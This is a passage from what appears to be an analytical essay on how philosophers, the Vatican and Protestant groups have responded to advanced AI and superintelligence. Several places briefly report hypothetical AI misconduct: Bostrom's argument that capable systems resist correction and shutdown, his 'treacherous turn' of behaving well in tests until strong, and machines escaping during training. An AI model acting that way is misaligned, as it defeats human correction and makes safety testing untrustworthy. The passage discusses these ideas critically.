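Philosophers outside theology did more work on control. Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper defined superintelligence and argued that it could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In a 2003 article he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turning the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) started from his view that intelligence and goals are independent. It argued that a very capable system, whatever its goal, is usually more likely to achieve it if the system stays switched on, keeps that goal and acquires resources. The system therefore has a reason to resist correction. It also has a reason to cooperate while it is weak and resist once it is strong, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", so good behaviour in tests would not prove that it was safe.

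Bostrom suggested that developers could either limit what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, or try to give it good goals. Limits might fail if the system is cleverer than the people who designed them. Good goals are hard to write down, as Wiener had seen, so Bostrom proposed having the system work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This would leave some of the moral reasoning to the machine, but philosophers would still have to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them.

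Bostrom's book was a best-seller, and some of its keenest readers went on to build AI. Sam Altman recommended it in a February 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped to found OpenAI that December. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, was already devoted to the subject. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that its purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from the intelligence explosion that Good had described.

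For superintelligence, the dates contradict the strong form of the claim that religious and ethical responses lag behind technical progress. People had noticed the problem by 1951 and had analysed it in detail by 2014. However, religious thinkers contributed little to the analysis of how to control such machines, and the analysis as a whole had hardly any effect on official positions before 2022.

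### Why the early work had little effect

In a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good called it "curious" that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. One reason was the field's record of failed forecasts, including his own, which gave readers grounds to ignore new ones. Herzfeld cites a 1970 *Life* article in which Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

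Theologians had also studied a kind of AI that was going out of use. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many of the important theologians and ethicists were responding to "classic AI", such as tax software, in which programmers write the rules and supply the knowledge. Machine learning systems extract patterns from large amounts of data, and by 2019 they could do things that few people had thought possible ten years before. The objection that a machine only follows its programmer's rules is much weaker when the programmers cannot predict what the machine will do. Hawley thinks that older reflections on personhood and agency are still relevant. The criticism does not apply to Wiener, who wrote about learning machines in 1960, or to Foerst, who chose Cog because it broke with the classic approach.

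Many people thought AGI was too remote to consider. In a 2015 commentary, GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* called the prospect of superior machines "an Artificial Problem" and said no one had yet made a system that was "even a little bit intelligent". Hawley, who took machine learning seriously, wrote that no computer code yet implemented a significant part of an AGI. Around 2023, Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Understanding AI from a Theological Perspective* still treated AGI and superintelligence as science fiction, though its subject, the theologian Simeon Xu, wanted colleagues to consider both.

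From about 2016 to 2021, companies, governments and professional bodies published many sets of ethical principles for AI, but few of them dealt with superintelligent machines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 of these documents in 2019 and identified eleven principles, none of which concerned AGI. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard examined 36 prominent documents in 2020 and found fairness in all of them and privacy in all but one. About 69 per cent called for human control of technology, but this mostly meant letting a person review an automated decision, such as a refused loan.

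A few documents did mention more capable systems. The last of the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, is that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and all humanity. An expert group advising the European Union took a more typical approach in 2019. Its seven requirements for trustworthy AI, as listed by Müller, include human oversight, privacy and accountability. The group mentioned AGI and superintelligence in a footnote, as possible long-term concerns that many people considered unrealistic.

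### Present harms or extreme risks?

The case for putting present harms first rests on evidence about identifiable people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 per cent of black people and 23 per cent of white people as higher risk. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The researcher Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, who had less to fear from such errors, and that the choice of which risk to discuss was itself unjust.

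Those who put extreme risks first reply that nobody could correct an extinction afterwards. Yampolskiy adds that a machine could endanger humanity merely by being indifferent to human survival. The urgency of the work depends on how quickly AI improves. *Superintelligence FAQ* concedes that if machines took fifty years to pass from average human ability to superintelligence, there would be little point in planning far ahead, because later generations would have more time and better resources. In a faster transition, people would have to rely on work they had already done.

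Extreme risks and present harms compete for researchers and money, but the surveys of guidelines contain no evidence that extreme risks had crowded out present harms by 2021. If anything, official bodies had neglected AGI. The public also seems able to worry about both. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether a foundation or a parliamentary committee would divide its attention as easily.

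Some problems are common to present-day programs and superintelligent machines. A court program that misjudges black defendants and a superintelligence that makes only paperclips both optimize a measure that differs from what people wanted. Wiener discussed unemployment, faulty medical diagnosis and human extermination in one short book, and his advice to keep a person in charge of a machine's purpose applied to all three.

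### Nordmann's "if and then" objection

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the most careful case against this kind of ethics in 2007. He was writing mainly about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, and the claims people were then making about human enhancement. He criticized arguments of the form "if this technology becomes possible, then we must deal with its consequences". Such arguments start with something that might happen, then treat it as settled and demand attention for it now, so that "the imagined future overwhelms the present". Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, which ethicists should not use on implausible futures while real problems go unexamined.

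This is often an accurate description of how people argue. It applies to anyone who concludes from Good's premises that an explosion is certain, without asking whether each generation of machines would improve enough on the last. But a writer can acknowledge the "if" by giving it a probability. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, Good, a statistician, assigned a small positive probability even to the existence of God, because otherwise no evidence could ever have changed his mind. A modest chance of a very large harm can justify some work in advance, though it doesn't determine how much.

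Part of the speculation has since become real. Fifteen years after Nordmann wrote, anyone with an internet connection could talk to a general-purpose machine. Machines have also been observed exploiting badly chosen goals. An ethicist who strictly followed his advice in 2007 would have postponed questions that developers soon had to answer. An intelligence explosion and a superintelligence that escapes control remain hypothetical.

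However, this test is too easy on the speculators because it is applied in hindsight. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in a magazine article about both intelligent robots and self-replicating nanotechnology. AI has since advanced enormously, but nobody has built the nanotechnology he feared. An ethicist reading the article at the time could not reliably tell which warning would matter. Following Jonas's advice to heed the bad prognosis would have meant preparing for both, and some of that effort would have been wasted.

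Nordmann's objection is strongest against work that depends on the details of an imagined technology. Foerst followed Cog's builders in thinking that human-like intelligence would need a human-like body and something like a childhood. The first machines to converse fluently with the public had learned from text and had neither. This does not affect her argument that dignity rests on a promise, but a church that had planned for humanoid robots in 1998 would have been poorly prepared for chatbots.

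## What has the Catholic Church said about advanced AI, and when?

In 1964, the year Wiener published *God and Golem*, Pope Paul VI praised a Jesuit computing centre at Gallarate, in northern Italy, where scholars were using machines to index the works of Thomas Aquinas. As Global Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) recounts, he thought that giving mechanical instruments a reflection of spiritual functions was close to sacred work. The Vatican's main statements on AI began in 2020 with a voluntary pledge. They differ a good deal in authority, and the weightiest is an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope.

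### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics together with Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. The signatories accepted a shared responsibility for keeping human beings at the centre of technological progress and adopted six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. For example, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and someone should be able to explain how it reached a decision. The Rome Call singles out facial recognition as needing regulation. Like most of the guidelines that companies and governments were publishing at the time, it does not mention AGI, superintelligence or machines that escape human control.

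The Call is soft law. It commits the Church to very little because the Academy cannot define doctrine, and no court can hold Microsoft to the six principles. But it was early, published 33 months before the release of ChatGPT.

In August 2023 the journalist Christopher Altieri complained, in Catholic World Report's *AI, the Vatican, and anthropological truths*, that "if everyone is responsible, then no one is". He asked who would legislate for whom, and whether through national laws, a treaty or something else. He also thought legislating in a hurry is always a bad idea, even when it is the least bad one available. Meeting both demands is hard, because the Church would have to say which institutions should act and then accept that they would act slowly.

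Altieri was responding to the news that Pope Francis would devote his message for the World Day of Peace, on 1 January 2024, to AI. In the message, Francis asked states to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI, and expected international organisations to help them apply it. He also warned that some technical advances might endanger human survival. In June 2024 he told the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Francis had therefore asked for a binding rule, the last of the four stages of response, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, though only states could make one.

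### *Antiqua et nova*

On 28 January 2025 two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published *Antiqua et nova*, a 117-paragraph note on artificial and human intelligence that Francis had commissioned. Unlike the Rome Call, it is an official statement of Church teaching.

The note also mentions AGI and superintelligence. The departments describe AGI as a single system that could work across all cognitive domains. They report that some people expect it to surpass human intellect one day, that others fear this would eclipse the human person, and that others look forward to it. They then discuss whether "intelligence" means the same thing in a machine as in a person, but do not say whether it is permissible to build such a system. The note gives superintelligence attention, the first stage of response, but little analysis.

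The departments discuss human extinction under the heading of war. They note that some researchers regard autonomous weapons as an "existential risk", because machines that can kill precisely without human direction are only a short step from machines that can destroy on a huge scale. They ask readers to take this danger seriously. People who study superintelligence have described other dangers too. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, starts with no weapons or enemies and destroys people to get their resources.

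The Vatican departments observe that AI can adapt to new situations and find solutions its programmers did not foresee. Wiener took the same observation as a warning about losing control, but the departments mainly conclude that whoever decides to use the system remains responsible for what it does. That principle is useful to a court dealing with a faulty medical diagnosis, but it offers much less protection against a system that nobody can switch off, because by then it may not matter who was responsible.

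Their warning about idolatry bears more directly on superintelligence. The departments think people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning, and that AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. People who worship AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humanity made it. Herzfeld had made a similar point in 2002 about machines as substitutes for God. The argument gives believers a reason to distrust the ambition to build a superintelligence, however the engineering turns out, but it offers governments no guidance on what to forbid.

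Whether the note was late depends on how AGI is defined. But the note treats AGI as hypothetical, and a reader in late 2026 will find that part more dated than the part on idols.

### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

The cardinals elected Leo XIV in May 2025. Two days later he told them he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that the Church now faced another one in AI. He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers. The Vatican released the new letter, about 42,000 words long in English, on 25 May.

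The Church has responded to AI much faster than it did to industrialization, if the count starts with ChatGPT. Leo XIII wrote after factories had been spreading through Europe for generations, and seven years after Germany had introduced the accident compensation that interested Ogburn. Leo XIV wrote less than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, though that was 75 years after Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

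According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo mainly argues that AI can be useful but is not neutral, because a system carries the values of the people who design, finance, train and deploy it. This matters most when the system helps decide who gets a job or a loan. He warns that instant answers can weaken judgement, that people can mistake simulated care for friendship, and that a few companies hold most of the data and computing power. He also expects AI to spread disinformation and to make killing in war quicker and more remote.

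Some of Leo's demands are fairly specific. He says employers who automate work should make verifiable commitments on jobs and retraining, and legislators should set age limits for children's access to digital devices and hold service providers accountable. In paragraph 67 he extends the universal destination of goods to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data. This old Catholic principle holds that the goods of the earth exist for everyone, so private owners have duties to people who lack them. Catholic writers have usually applied it to land. Global Catholic asks what it could mean for an algorithm that a company has spent billions developing, and finds that Leo speaks of sharing and access without specifying either.

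An encyclical commits the Church more firmly than a departmental note does. Bishops and Catholic universities will have to take account of it, and Catholic politicians will have to answer people who quote it. It cannot bind AI developers, and Dan Rober, a scholar of Catholicism at Sacred Heart University, told Axios that its biggest effect may depend on whether Leo's language enters debates about regulation.

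### The encyclical on the speed of AI

Leo concedes in paragraph 98 that statements about AI go out of date quickly. This had already happened to theologians: Hawley found in 2019 that many of them had been responding to older kinds of programs. Leo relies mostly on principles much older than computers, such as human dignity and the common good, so his conclusions don't depend on the current engineering except where he describes the technology itself, as in paragraph 99 on what machines lack. But principles this general may not settle what to do about a particular system.

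In paragraph 106 he describes an imbalance between technical growth and the slower development of norms and institutions, and defends a slower pace of adoption. His view is close to the weak form of the claim that ethics lags. Slower adoption would also help with Collingridge's dilemma. If schools and hospitals waited, more of the harms would come to light before people depended on the technology too much to give it up.

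It would do less about superintelligence, because development can continue without adoption. A hospital could wait ten years before using an AI system while the developer trained several successors. A superintelligence could also be dangerous before anyone adopted it, if it escaped its makers during training or testing. A ban on building one would have to apply to the developers, whatever their customers did.

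Leo also draws on an older Catholic argument that moral progress lags behind technical power, quoting Paul VI and Romano Guardini. Guardini, an Italian-born priest who taught in Germany, argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern people had gained enormous power without learning to use it well, and that they tended to assume any increase in power was progress. Paul VI, who had been so hopeful at Gallarate, told the Food and Agriculture Organization in 1970 that the most astonishing scientific and economic advances would turn against humanity unless moral and social progress accompanied them. Pope Francis took up both men's arguments in his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'*.

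Guardini's lag is in people's character, so unlike Ogburn's, it can't be closed by passing a good law. A country could have excellent laws on AI and still be full of people unfit to use it. Education might help, and so might self-discipline, which is presumably why Leo suggests in paragraph 140 that people learn to "fast" from AI to protect their capacity to think.

However, a lag in moral character is very hard to measure. Nobody can say when people should have become wise enough for nuclear power or the internet, and preachers in almost any century could have said that technology had advanced faster than virtue. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't show that AI is a special case unless misusing power now does more harm than it used to, as Jonas thought it did.

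Leo XIV also admits in the encyclical that the Church itself can lag. He acknowledges its long delay in condemning slavery, accepts that the papacy tolerated or even legitimised forms of subjugation, and asks forgiveness. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to reduce non-Christians to perpetual servitude. Leo XIII condemned slavery in a letter to the bishops of Brazil in May 1888, about a week before Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. Many legislators had acted against slavery before the Church condemned it, which was not the case with in vitro fertilisation.

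Leo uses the memory as a warning about the AI industry, in which poorly paid workers label data and filter out disturbing material, and children mine the minerals for the hardware. He regards this as a new form of slavery. His example also shows that moral authorities, and not only politicians, can be slow to recognize a wrong. Popes believed that every person is made in the image of God, but for centuries they failed to apply that principle to slaves.

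### What it means to "disarm" AI

Leo's best-known demand is that people disarm AI. In his first words as pope, he spoke of a peace that is "unarmed and disarming", and in paragraph 110 he calls the verb "disarm" "close to my heart". PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* (2026) reports that he chose it knowing its force, because he thought the moment needed words capable of "awakening consciences".

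He defines disarming AI as freeing it from the mentality of "armed" competition, which he sees as economic and cognitive as well as military. According to the article *‘AI needs to be disarmed’*, he says that to disarm "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity".

Leo demands that people keep effective control over any decision to kill, and he condemns autonomous weapons partly because they make war easier to wage. He also objects to the new AI monopolies, which have far more knowledge, money and political influence than the public. He wants politicians to govern the technology from the design stage onwards, and in paragraph 107 he discusses who decides an AI system's morality.

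Pope Leo XIV's use of the word "disarm" drew harsh criticism from people who took it as an attack on AI. Vatican Observatory's *What does Pope Leo XIV mean when he calls to disarm AI* replies that some outlets had reported on the encyclical without reading or understanding it, and quotes Leo's definition from paragraph 110. This answers anyone who thinks Leo wants to abolish AI, but it doesn't explain how rivals who distrust one another would disarm.

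Global Catholic makes a better objection, that Leo treats the technology industry too much as a single bloc. Silicon Valley includes people who pursue profit without restraint, but also AI safety researchers whose motives are not far from the pope's. The commentary argues that distinguishing between these groups would have made disarmament a more practical proposal. It also doubts Leo's comparison of the AI race to the Tower of Babel, because Babel's builders had one project, whereas many companies and governments are developing AI with no single architect.

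Both objections matter for superintelligence. If Babel had one architect, persuading them would have been enough to stop it. Competing companies can each agree with Leo and still keep building, so he is right to attack the competition itself. Safety researchers are the people inside the companies most likely to help him.

### Superintelligence in the encyclical

Leo does not emphasize superintelligence. None of the five warnings Axios highlights concerns a machine that its makers cannot control. Global Catholic identifies at least five new elements of doctrine, on matters such as monopoly, property and forced labour, but none is about a machine more capable than people. Leo's phrase about preventing technology from "dominating humanity" could cover such a machine, but in context it reads more naturally as a warning about the people and companies that own the technology.

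He discusses transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits by technical means. He respects its desire for a fuller life but rejects its assumption that people can achieve one by perfecting their tools. In Christian belief, God became human and shared human weakness, and fulfilment is a gift that nobody can engineer. This argument is about what people should want. A company could accept it completely and build a superintelligence only to cure malaria, and the machine could still be uncontrollable.

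Disarmament in Leo's sense would make the problem of control easier to work on but would not solve it. A defender of the encyclical could say that stopping the race would remove the main reason for building such a machine carelessly. This is a strong argument, because companies under less pressure could spend longer on tests. Even so, a monopolist with plenty of time might still give a very capable system the wrong goal, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did, or be deceived by Bostrom's treacherous turn.

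For a technology that might be irreversible, Jonas's rule favors speaking early. Pius XII did so when he condemned attempts to create a test-tube baby before the first one was born. The defender might add that a pope should not stake his authority on a machine that does not exist, but waiting would be prudent only if the Church could easily speak again later.

### The Vatican's commission on AI

On 16 May 2026, the day after he signed the encyclical, Leo created a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions. They include the departments for doctrine, culture and communication, and the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. The institutions take turns coordinating the commission for a year each, starting with the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the department for social questions, under Cardinal Michael Czerny.

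The commission gives the Church a permanent body that can return to the subject between papal documents, which it had lacked. If statements about AI become outdated as quickly as Leo says, the commission may prove as important as the encyclical, since popes usually publish encyclicals years apart. Having seven institutions should mean that scientists and theologians read each other's drafts, but it could also slow the work, because all seven have to agree and the coordinator changes every year. The last institution won't take its turn as coordinator until 2032, while the time horizons that METR measures were doubling every few months in 2026.

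In December 2024 the government of Vatican City issued binding guidelines on how its offices may use AI, including a ban on discriminatory uses. They came into force on 1 January 2025. The Church has therefore reached the fourth stage of response, but only within Vatican City, which covers less than half a square kilometre and has no one trying to build AGI.

### Benanti's conditions for superintelligence

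Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches moral philosophy at LUISS university in Rome and advises the Vatican on AI, addressed superintelligence directly before the encyclical appeared. Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, called it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to hand critical decisions over to them. He set three conditions for developing a superintelligence:

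1. Its developers must be under sufficient oversight.
2. There must be a broad, verified scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably.
3. The public must clearly consent.

The second and third nearly match the tests in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Benanti also wants binding international treaties and "red lines", with independent bodies to enforce them. He would never allow AI to make lethal decisions in war, courts or hospitals. He also proposes a right to live free of AI.

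These conditions put the burden of proof on the developer, so a company could not proceed merely because critics had failed to show that its machine was dangerous. This resembles Jonas's preference for the bad prognosis, with the advantage that Benanti says what would end the ban. An atheist could accept all three conditions, because none depends on Benanti's belief that human intelligence has a divine origin.

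The conditions are hard to apply. Scientists would have to agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built it, because building one to test would already break the rule. It is also unclear whose consent would count. Americans might approve of a superintelligence built by an American company, while people in Kenya and Peru would face the same risk without a vote. If Benanti means that everyone affected must agree, the condition may be impossible to satisfy, which would make the conditional ban permanent. A supporter might reply that a permanent ban is better than risking other people's lives.

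Benanti also argues that AI systems must remain legal objects, because rights belong only to beings capable of duties and moral reflection. As he states it, this argument would also deny rights to newborn babies, which the Church insists they have, because babies have no duties and cannot reflect on morality. He could answer that a baby belongs to a kind of being that normally develops those capacities, but then he would have to explain why no machine could ever belong to such a kind. One commenter on the article thought it unwise to torture something just because people believe it has no soul, and preferred to err on the side of compassion.

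The article is an opinion piece and has none of the authority of papal teaching. A Catholic legislator who wanted to ban superintelligence could use it as a draft, but could not cite it to other Catholics as settled Church teaching.

### The address to AI scientists

Leo returned to the subject on 30 October 2026 in an address to AI scientists. According to Catholic World News, he told them that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, but for a different reason from Benanti's: it would obscure human responsibility. If a machine could be held guilty, the company that built it could blame the machine. Legal personhood for AI would thus make it even harder to identify the responsible legal entity, a difficulty Müller noted. Leo's argument avoids the problem about babies because it does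 not depend on what machines lack. It is also narrower, since a law could protect a machine from cruelty without making it liable for anything.

He then said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the institutions needed to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing. In terms of the four stages, Leo believes that attention and much of the analysis are complete, official positions exist, and the delay is in binding rules. Altieri made a similar point in 2023, when he compared the Vatican's principles to the news that water is wet and asked how anyone would apply them.

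Good evidence supports Leo on the ordinary uses of AI. In 2019, Jobin and her colleagues found wide agreement on transparency and fairness. It is clear without another document that a court should not use a program that is biased against black defendants, but no one has the power to inspect the program and stop the court from using it.

The claim is weaker for superintelligence. The guidelines that Jobin surveyed contained little about it, and people still disagree about whether anyone may build one, on what evidence and with whose consent. Even the encyclical has gaps of this kind. An international institution could not apply the universal destination of goods to a company's algorithms without first deciding whether that means publishing them, licensing them cheaply or taxing the profits. Moor called this kind of gap a conceptual vacuum, and it belongs to the stage of analysis. Leo may agree,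 since he said "many" principles rather than all of them.

His call for international institutions is also in some tension with the encyclical's preference for shared, local responsibility. Its model is the biblical Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a stretch to repair. Mirela Oliva, a philosopher at the University of St. Thomas, told Axios that Leo wants people to develop new guidelines for AI "from the bottom up rather than top down". This approach could work well for schools, which can each decide how their pupils use a chatbot, but it would not work for superintelligence, because one developer that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

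Catholic teaching can resolve this through the principle of subsidiarity, which Leo uses in the encyclical to argue against the power of the platforms. Under this principle, higher authorities should leave to lower ones whatever the lower ones can do properly, and should act where they cannot. On that basis, Pope John XXIII argued in 1963 for a worldwide public authority to deal with problems too large for any single state. Controlling superintelligence is clearly such a problem.

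The Church has some experience of trying to create a rule of this kind. The Holy See, through which the pope conducts diplomacy, can sign treaties in its own right, and in September 2017 it was among the first to ratify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty came into force in 2021, but it binds only the states that have joined it, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

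## How have other religious communities responded?

Few other religious leaders can issue a text with the reach of a papal encyclical. Southern Baptists vote on resolutions once a year, and most Anglican and Orthodox churches govern themselves country by country. Jews, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus rely largely on scholars and teachers, whose authority depends on who accepts it. An early statement from one of these communities may therefore represent millions of people or only its author. American evangelicals have the clearest record of dated texts, which begins more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

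### Southern Baptists and the aim of acting early

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released an evangelical statement of principles on AI in Washington in April 2019, ten months before the Vatican's Rome Call. The commission handles moral and political questions for the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Christianity Today (2019) reported that about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed the statement at first. Its drafters wanted churches to engage with AI early, "rather than responding to these issues after they have already affected our communities".

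The full text, reprinted in ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), has twelve articles, each with an affirmation and a denial. None uses the words AGI or superintelligence, but in Article 12 the drafters anticipate AI that will "far surpass many human abilities". They say Christians need not fear it, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan. This offers limited reassurance, since a believer can trust in the final outcome and still expect a catastrophe on the way. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe, and few Christians thought it had defeated God's purposes.

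Article 11 is more useful. It says that people must never delegate governing authority to AI, "even in a highly advanced state", because God gave that authority to human beings alone. A legislator could apply this rule to a superintelligence without knowing how it worked. But the rule covers only power that people hand over. It does not address a machine taking control without permission, which Turing predicted in 1951.

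Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical and AI scientist quoted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), was encouraged that religious leaders were considering new technology but found the document "disappointing".

The Southern Baptist Convention as a whole took a position in June 2023, when its messengers, the delegates whom local churches send to the annual meeting, passed the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. ChatGPT had been released six and a half months earlier, and Pope Francis's World Day of Peace message came about six and a half months later. The committee that drafted the resolution had debated "whether it was time", its vice chair told Baptist Press (2023). In the resolution, the messengers expect AI to surpass human ability "in particular ways" and call on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate it with the utmost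 care. They do not mention a machine that surpasses people in general. Resolutions are "not binding on the conscience" of any Southern Baptist, as a former head of the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission explains in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), but they indicate what most Southern Baptists think at the time.

The messengers promised, in almost the same words as in 2019, to shape AI before it affected their churches. Two years later the ERLC conceded that this had not happened. In the foreword to its 2025 guide, its research director wrote that theological and ethical reflection on new technologies is "not keeping pace with their arrival". The admission is striking because the ERLC published earlier than nearly any other religious institution. The guide suggests an explanation, which is that pastors had principles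 in 2019 but waited six years for advice on how to apply them. It works through situations they were already facing, such as a pastor who preaches lightly edited sermons drafted by AI, and a lonely teenager who is attached to a chatbot and discusses self-harm with it.

Messengers to the Alabama Baptists' state convention adopted a resolution on the pace of AI on 17–18 November 2026. The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026) reports that nobody changed it from the floor. According to Yaffee's *'No machine bears the image of God'* (2026), the messengers asked elected leaders and developers for enough patience to ensure that the rate of development does not impair people's ability "to understand, test, and govern these systems". They also defined AI broadly enough to include "every such system by whatever name it may be called". This definition avoids the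 dispute over what counts as AGI and will not go out of date when the next model appears. But it treats a spam filter and a superintelligence alike, so a legislator could not tell from it which systems call for the most patience.

### AI in the pulpit

Most official Protestant work concerns the AI that churches already use. In September 2025 Lifeway, the Southern Baptist publishing house, surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 61 per cent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67 per cent among those who hold evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent among the rest. Respondents were evenly split on whether a pastor may use AI to help prepare a sermon, with 44 per cent seeing nothing wrong with it and 43 per cent disagreeing.

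They were just as divided on whether they wanted to hear about the subject in church. About 42 per cent would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI, and 43 per cent would not. Half of those aged 18 to 29 wanted one, but only a third of those over 65. So the delay in many congregations is partly due to members not wanting to hear about AI in church. Lifeway did not ask about AGI or superintelligence, so its figures don't show whether churchgoers would support a ban on either.

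Pastors are no further ahead. Lifeway also surveyed 1,003 pastors by phone, and The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) reports that 10 per cent used AI regularly, 32 per cent were experimenting with it, 18 per cent were deliberately avoiding it and 20 per cent were ignoring it.

Southern Baptist pastors, professors and officials met in Brentwood, Tennessee, in April 2026 to write guidance for ministers. The result, Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), came out on 8 June, two weeks after the Vatican released Leo XIV's encyclical. The presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries support it. The *Brentwood Statement* tells ministers to be open about their use of AI, to keep church members' personal information out of it, and never to let it replace counselling.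 It bases this guidance on the belief that Christian ministry forms the minister as well as the congregation, so a pastor who has a machine study the Bible for him may deliver a sound sermon without having learned anything.

That argument would hold however good the machine became, unlike the warning that AI systems "routinely make mistakes". But the argument is about ministry. The drafters do not discuss whether anyone should build a superintelligence, and the denomination's latest view on that question dates from 2019.

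### Evangelicals on machines nobody can control

Evangelicals have addressed AGI mostly in open letters. On 21 May 2025 two ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Donald Trump. In the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they welcome AI tools that cure diseases but reject "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They ask the president to set up an advisory council, with religious members, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also draw on religious wisdom to warn against a world in which people no longer need to work.

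Yet the same letter says of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win." The two demands are compatible if the race is to build useful tools. But Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the president had accepted the view that the United States was racing China to AGI. Winning that race could mean building the kind of machine the ministers reject, unless someone learns to control it first. They do not say what the country should do if China gets close to AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

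The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed the letter, though his signature did not commit its members. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists, and Perrigo saw this as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups. The pastors had their own reasons for signing, though a sceptic might conclude that campaigners were borrowing their influence. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, who had been writing about AI for years, co-signed the letter and called it "fairly well-worded" in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025).

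Religious groups also defended US states' power to make binding rules on AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) describes a coalition against the ban that included the National Association of Evangelicals and Mormon Women for Ethical Government. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, a margin so wide that nobody can say how much difference the religious opposition made. When supporters tried to revive the ban in a defence bill that November, faith leaders wrote again, in a letter published by ARI (2025), an AI policy advocacy group. They warned that the ban would exclude "communities of faith and conscience" from decisions about schools, courts and hospitals.

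In Britain the debate turned to human extinction in September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Within a fortnight Evangelicals Now had asked several Christian scientists and ministers for their views in *AI takeover*. Gavin Merrifield, of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt found talk of extinction "overblown" but thought AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer networks. The Durham theologian and astrophysicist David Wilkinson recalled the Tower of Babel and advised people to "tread carefully".

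The biophysicist David Watts was the most dismissive, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". He also pointed out that robots need electricity and people do not, and expected rival superintelligent machines to fight one another. Neither point is very comforting. Modern cities depend on electricity for water and food, and Bostrom's argument implies that a capable machine would protect its power supply. A war between superintelligences might also kill people. Merrifield's suspicion of the companies' motives is more reasonable, but their warnings could be true even if they are self-interested.

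These responses came from individuals answering a journalist and were not official church positions. They came within days, so attention, one of the four stages, was prompt. Their disagreement shows why an official position might take longer.

### Anglican, Orthodox and Latter-day Saint voices

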